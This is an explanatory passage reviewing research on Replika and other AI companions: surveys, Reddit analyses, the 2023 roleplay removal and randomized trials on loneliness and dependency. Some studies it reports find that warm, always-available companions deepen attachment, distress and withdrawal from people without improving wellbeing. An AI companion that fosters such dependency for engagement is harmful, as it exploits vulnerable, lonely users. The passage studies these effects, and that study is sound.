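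In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for breaches of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, given them inadequate privacy information and failed to check their ages. None of these findings concerned dependency. Kuyda told Rödder that the matter had been resolved and was mostly about "simple things" such as an age gate, which Replika has had since 2023. Rödder noted that new users still only have to state their age. Kuyda rejected identity checks, partly because Luka would have to store users' government IDs alongside very sensitive data.

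California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and addresses dependency a little more directly. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. Mills notes that individuals can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. These rules go beyond bans, contrary to Kuyda's description of what regulation can do. But the break reminders would do little for Replika's users, because Luka officially admits only adults.

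## What research on Replika's users shows about loneliness and dependency

When Rödder asked Kuyda about isolation in October 2025, Kuyda cited "a study we did with Harvard that was published in Nature", which she said showed that Replika could reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study that fits this description came from Stanford. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) appeared in npj Mental Health Research, a specialist journal from the publisher of Nature. Its funding came from a Stanford institute, according to its *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024).

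Kuyda had described the study accurately in early 2024, when she told The Cognitive Revolution that it was Stanford's work and that Luka had been "completely on the sidelines", apart from explaining the app and giving the researchers access to users. She later undersold the study, since its independence from Luka is one of its strengths.

### The Stanford survey

In late 2021, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% scored as lonely, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Earlier studies had found loneliness in about 53% of American students. Yet 90% of the Replika users felt they had medium or high social support.

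The best-known result is that 30 participants (3%), answering open questions about how Replika had affected their lives, wrote without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. About half of all participants valued it as a friend or companion, while 36.7% reported no positive outcome. Among the participants other than those 30, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8% said it had displaced those relationships. The remaining 69% reported neither effect, so the roughly three-to-one ratio of stimulation to displacement is based on a minority of the answers.

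The thirty accounts are good evidence that Replika can help someone in a crisis, but they can't show how much it reduces suicidal thinking. The study had no control group of non-users, and its "comparison group" was the other 976 users. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, guessed that about 14% of Replika's users might have suicidal thoughts, and estimated that the app had reduced such thoughts by about a quarter. Kuyda called his summary of the study "fantastic". But a single survey can't show how many people had these thoughts before they joined, or how many developed them afterwards. Replika also referred users to crisis lines when they mentioned suicide, so some of the help may have come from those lines.

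Testimonials have the same weakness. Kuyda often hears from grateful users and remembers a 19-year-old from Texas who wrote in 2017 that her Replika had talked her out of suicide. Luka can't learn from that email how many people had the opposite experience.

### Why surveying current users isn't enough

Suppose a survey finds that 100 current Replika users have an average loneliness score of 6 out of 10. They may have averaged 8 when they joined and become less lonely because of Replika. Or they may have already averaged 6, because the app attracts lonely people, and stayed the same.

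A third possibility is that 200 people joined with a loneliness score of 7, and Replika lowered the score to 6 for half of them and raised it to 8 for the other half. If the lonelier half then deleted the app, the survey would reach only the people Replika had helped. Their average would be 6, the same survey result as in the other two cases, even though the average for all 200 would still be 7.

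Asking users whether they feel better wouldn't solve this, because in the third case everyone still using the app would say yes. Maples and colleagues excluded anyone who had used Replika for a month or less, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether loneliness drew the students to the app. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, so their sample also leaves out people who quit.

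### Harvard's experiments with other chatbots

Harvard researchers have also studied loneliness, which may be why Kuyda mixed up the two universities. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, say an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors inspired their work. But they analyzed conversations from Cleverbot, a much older chatbot, and ran their experiments with chatbots other than Replika.

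In one experiment, researchers measured people's loneliness before and after a conversation. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, the benefit recurred over a week. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than how competently the chatbot managed the conversation.

This is better evidence than a survey provides that a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. But a week is too short to detect the gradual isolation Kuyda fears.

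### What users' posts reveal about dependency

Early evidence of dependency came from a 2022 study by Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues, who examined nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Many users felt less alone, and some preferred Replika to their friends because it listened without judging them. Laestadius told Scientific American that being able to have one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency". The study is now mostly of historical interest, because Replika's language models were much cruder when the posts were written.

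De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues call this kind of evidence anecdotal in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). People who already have mental health problems may be more likely to use Replika, so distress among its users doesn't show that the app caused it.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Replika users on Reddit with Reddit users who didn't use AI companions. The study covered nearly 2,000 active Replika users and found more signs of distress in their language over time, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the study, said that Replika's constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding and that "over time, people stop reaching out."

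That is very close to what Kuyda predicted about engagement-driven companions. The comparison groups make the study stronger than a collection of posts, but people still chose whether to use Replika. If a man downloads it after his wife leaves him, his posts may become sadder because of the divorce rather than the app.

In November 2026, Kuletskaya (2026) described a newer study in the Kommersant article *«Близость по запросу»* ("Intimacy on demand"). She wrote that the researchers analyzed over 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 Americans who use it, and she named the journal but not the researchers. The details match *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026), which analyzed 1,131 posts and surveyed 610 people.

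Kuletskaya reports that users rated their wellbeing higher when the companion seemed more caring and emotionally responsive, but also worried more about having no control over the relationship. Abboud and colleagues instead associate warmth and availability with greater wellbeing and a "positive" dependence, meaning reliance on a relationship to meet one's needs, which isn't necessarily harmful. They associate the companion's emotional abilities and the company's control over it with users feeling less powerful and more vulnerable. The survey can't show what caused what, but the finding about company control is plausible because Luka had already shown how much power it had.

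### The removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay, a subscriber feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had joined in sexual conversations now replied "let's change the subject".

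Kuyda gave a different reason at the time. She told The Cognitive Revolution that unfiltered models had become too hard to make safe, and that no one had pressured Luka. She wanted Replika to stay in "the PG-13 zone", which still allowed romance.

Users described heartbreak and "sexual rejection", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the change and found that users mourned and their mental health worsened, much as when people lose a partner. In a small survey reported by PsyPost, many people in romantic relationships with their Replikas blamed the developers and saw the companion as a fellow victim. One said of their Replika, "I needed to be here for her and I did."

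On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original Replikas, with erotic roleplay restored. Kuyda later said that users protest such filters because they want to feel accepted however they present themselves. Users can feel rejected when a companion that has always accepted them refuses them for the first time.

Luka's change to the companions was a better test of attachment than a survey, because it affected users whether or not they were already struggling. Some people evidently found the loss hard to bear, which is one sign of dependency. It is unclear how many did. Kuyda called the upset users a small minority, but in the same podcast episode she estimated that 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, far more than the "small number" she later mentioned to Rödder.

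The size of the outcry is also a poor guide to how attached users were. Some subscribers had paid $299.99 for lifetime access and had reason to complain about losing a feature even if they felt nothing for their Replika. Kuyda recalled that users had complained just as loudly when Luka stopped letting them choose a profile picture.

Kuyda considered upgrades to the language model a bigger problem than the filters. She said in early 2024 that a filter stops a companion from doing certain things, while a new model replaces its personality. When Luka released a smarter model, users "completely lost it" and asked where their Lucy or John had gone. Luka then phased in the change over weeks and months and kept a "legacy model" for users who wouldn't switch. It was still doing so in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest.

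These users' choice to stay on the old model is strong evidence of attachment, since they preferred a familiar companion to a more capable one. It is weaker evidence of dependency, because someone can refuse an upgrade and still have a job, a marriage and plenty of friends. Kuyda hasn't said how many people use the old model or how they are doing. Keeping it available spares them a painful loss and retains them as customers. Shutting it down would reveal much more about which users were dependent, but it could hurt those users.

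### Randomized trials

The best evidence comes from trials that assign people to a chatbot at random, so lonely people can't select themselves into one group. Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a much larger trial with a different chatbot in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Guingrich and Graziano summarize two other 2025 trials, led by Chandra and Fang.

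| Trial | Participants and duration | Chatbot | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | A modified Llama model | Warmer and colder versions of the same model | Warmer versions increased attachment but not wellbeing |
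| Chandra and colleagues | 149 people, 10 minutes a day for 5 weeks | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi | Using AI and the internet as usual | Attachment rose, but dependency did not |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, at least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | ChatGPT | Different voices and topics, with no group going without a chatbot | Slightly less loneliness and less socializing over time |

Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness with the 20-question UCLA scale that Kuyda had mentioned to Fridman. After three weeks, Replika users were neither more nor less lonely than people who had played Wordle and other New York Times games. But only 155 people finished the study, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

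The Replika group reported wanting company or support more than the word-game group did after one and two weeks, though not after three. This might mean that Replika encouraged people to seek each other out, as Kuyda hopes. But participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now", and someone might also agree with that because a chatbot had left them feeling alone.

Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. So Replika wasn't especially habit-forming for people recruited through a paid research site. They hadn't sought out a companion, and they didn't have to pay for anything, so most probably never tried the romantic features. The result is reassuring about the average person, but it is weak evidence about the lonely subscribers critics worry about.

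The trial also gives a reason to be careful with testimonials. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but their scores on a standard social health questionnaire were no better.

To study the effects of relationship-seeking behavior in chatbots, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of one language model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed a personal interest in the user. Participants discussed either personal matters or British politics.

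At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in having AI companions in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with cold versions.

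In 23% of participants, this sadness grew over the month even as they liked the chatbot less. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, one more would show the pattern than if they had discussed politics with a cold one. The pattern is at most an early warning sign, because a person can show it without neglecting friends or being harmed. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at a goodbye is normal.

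This trial didn't test Replika, but it supports Kuyda's case against engagement because the moderately warm version was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment. Testing on new users, as Luka did, would overestimate how much people will like a warm companion a month later.

The trials provide less evidence about heavy use. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who talked to the chatbot longer were lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence. The differences were small. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so long conversations may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have chosen to talk longer.
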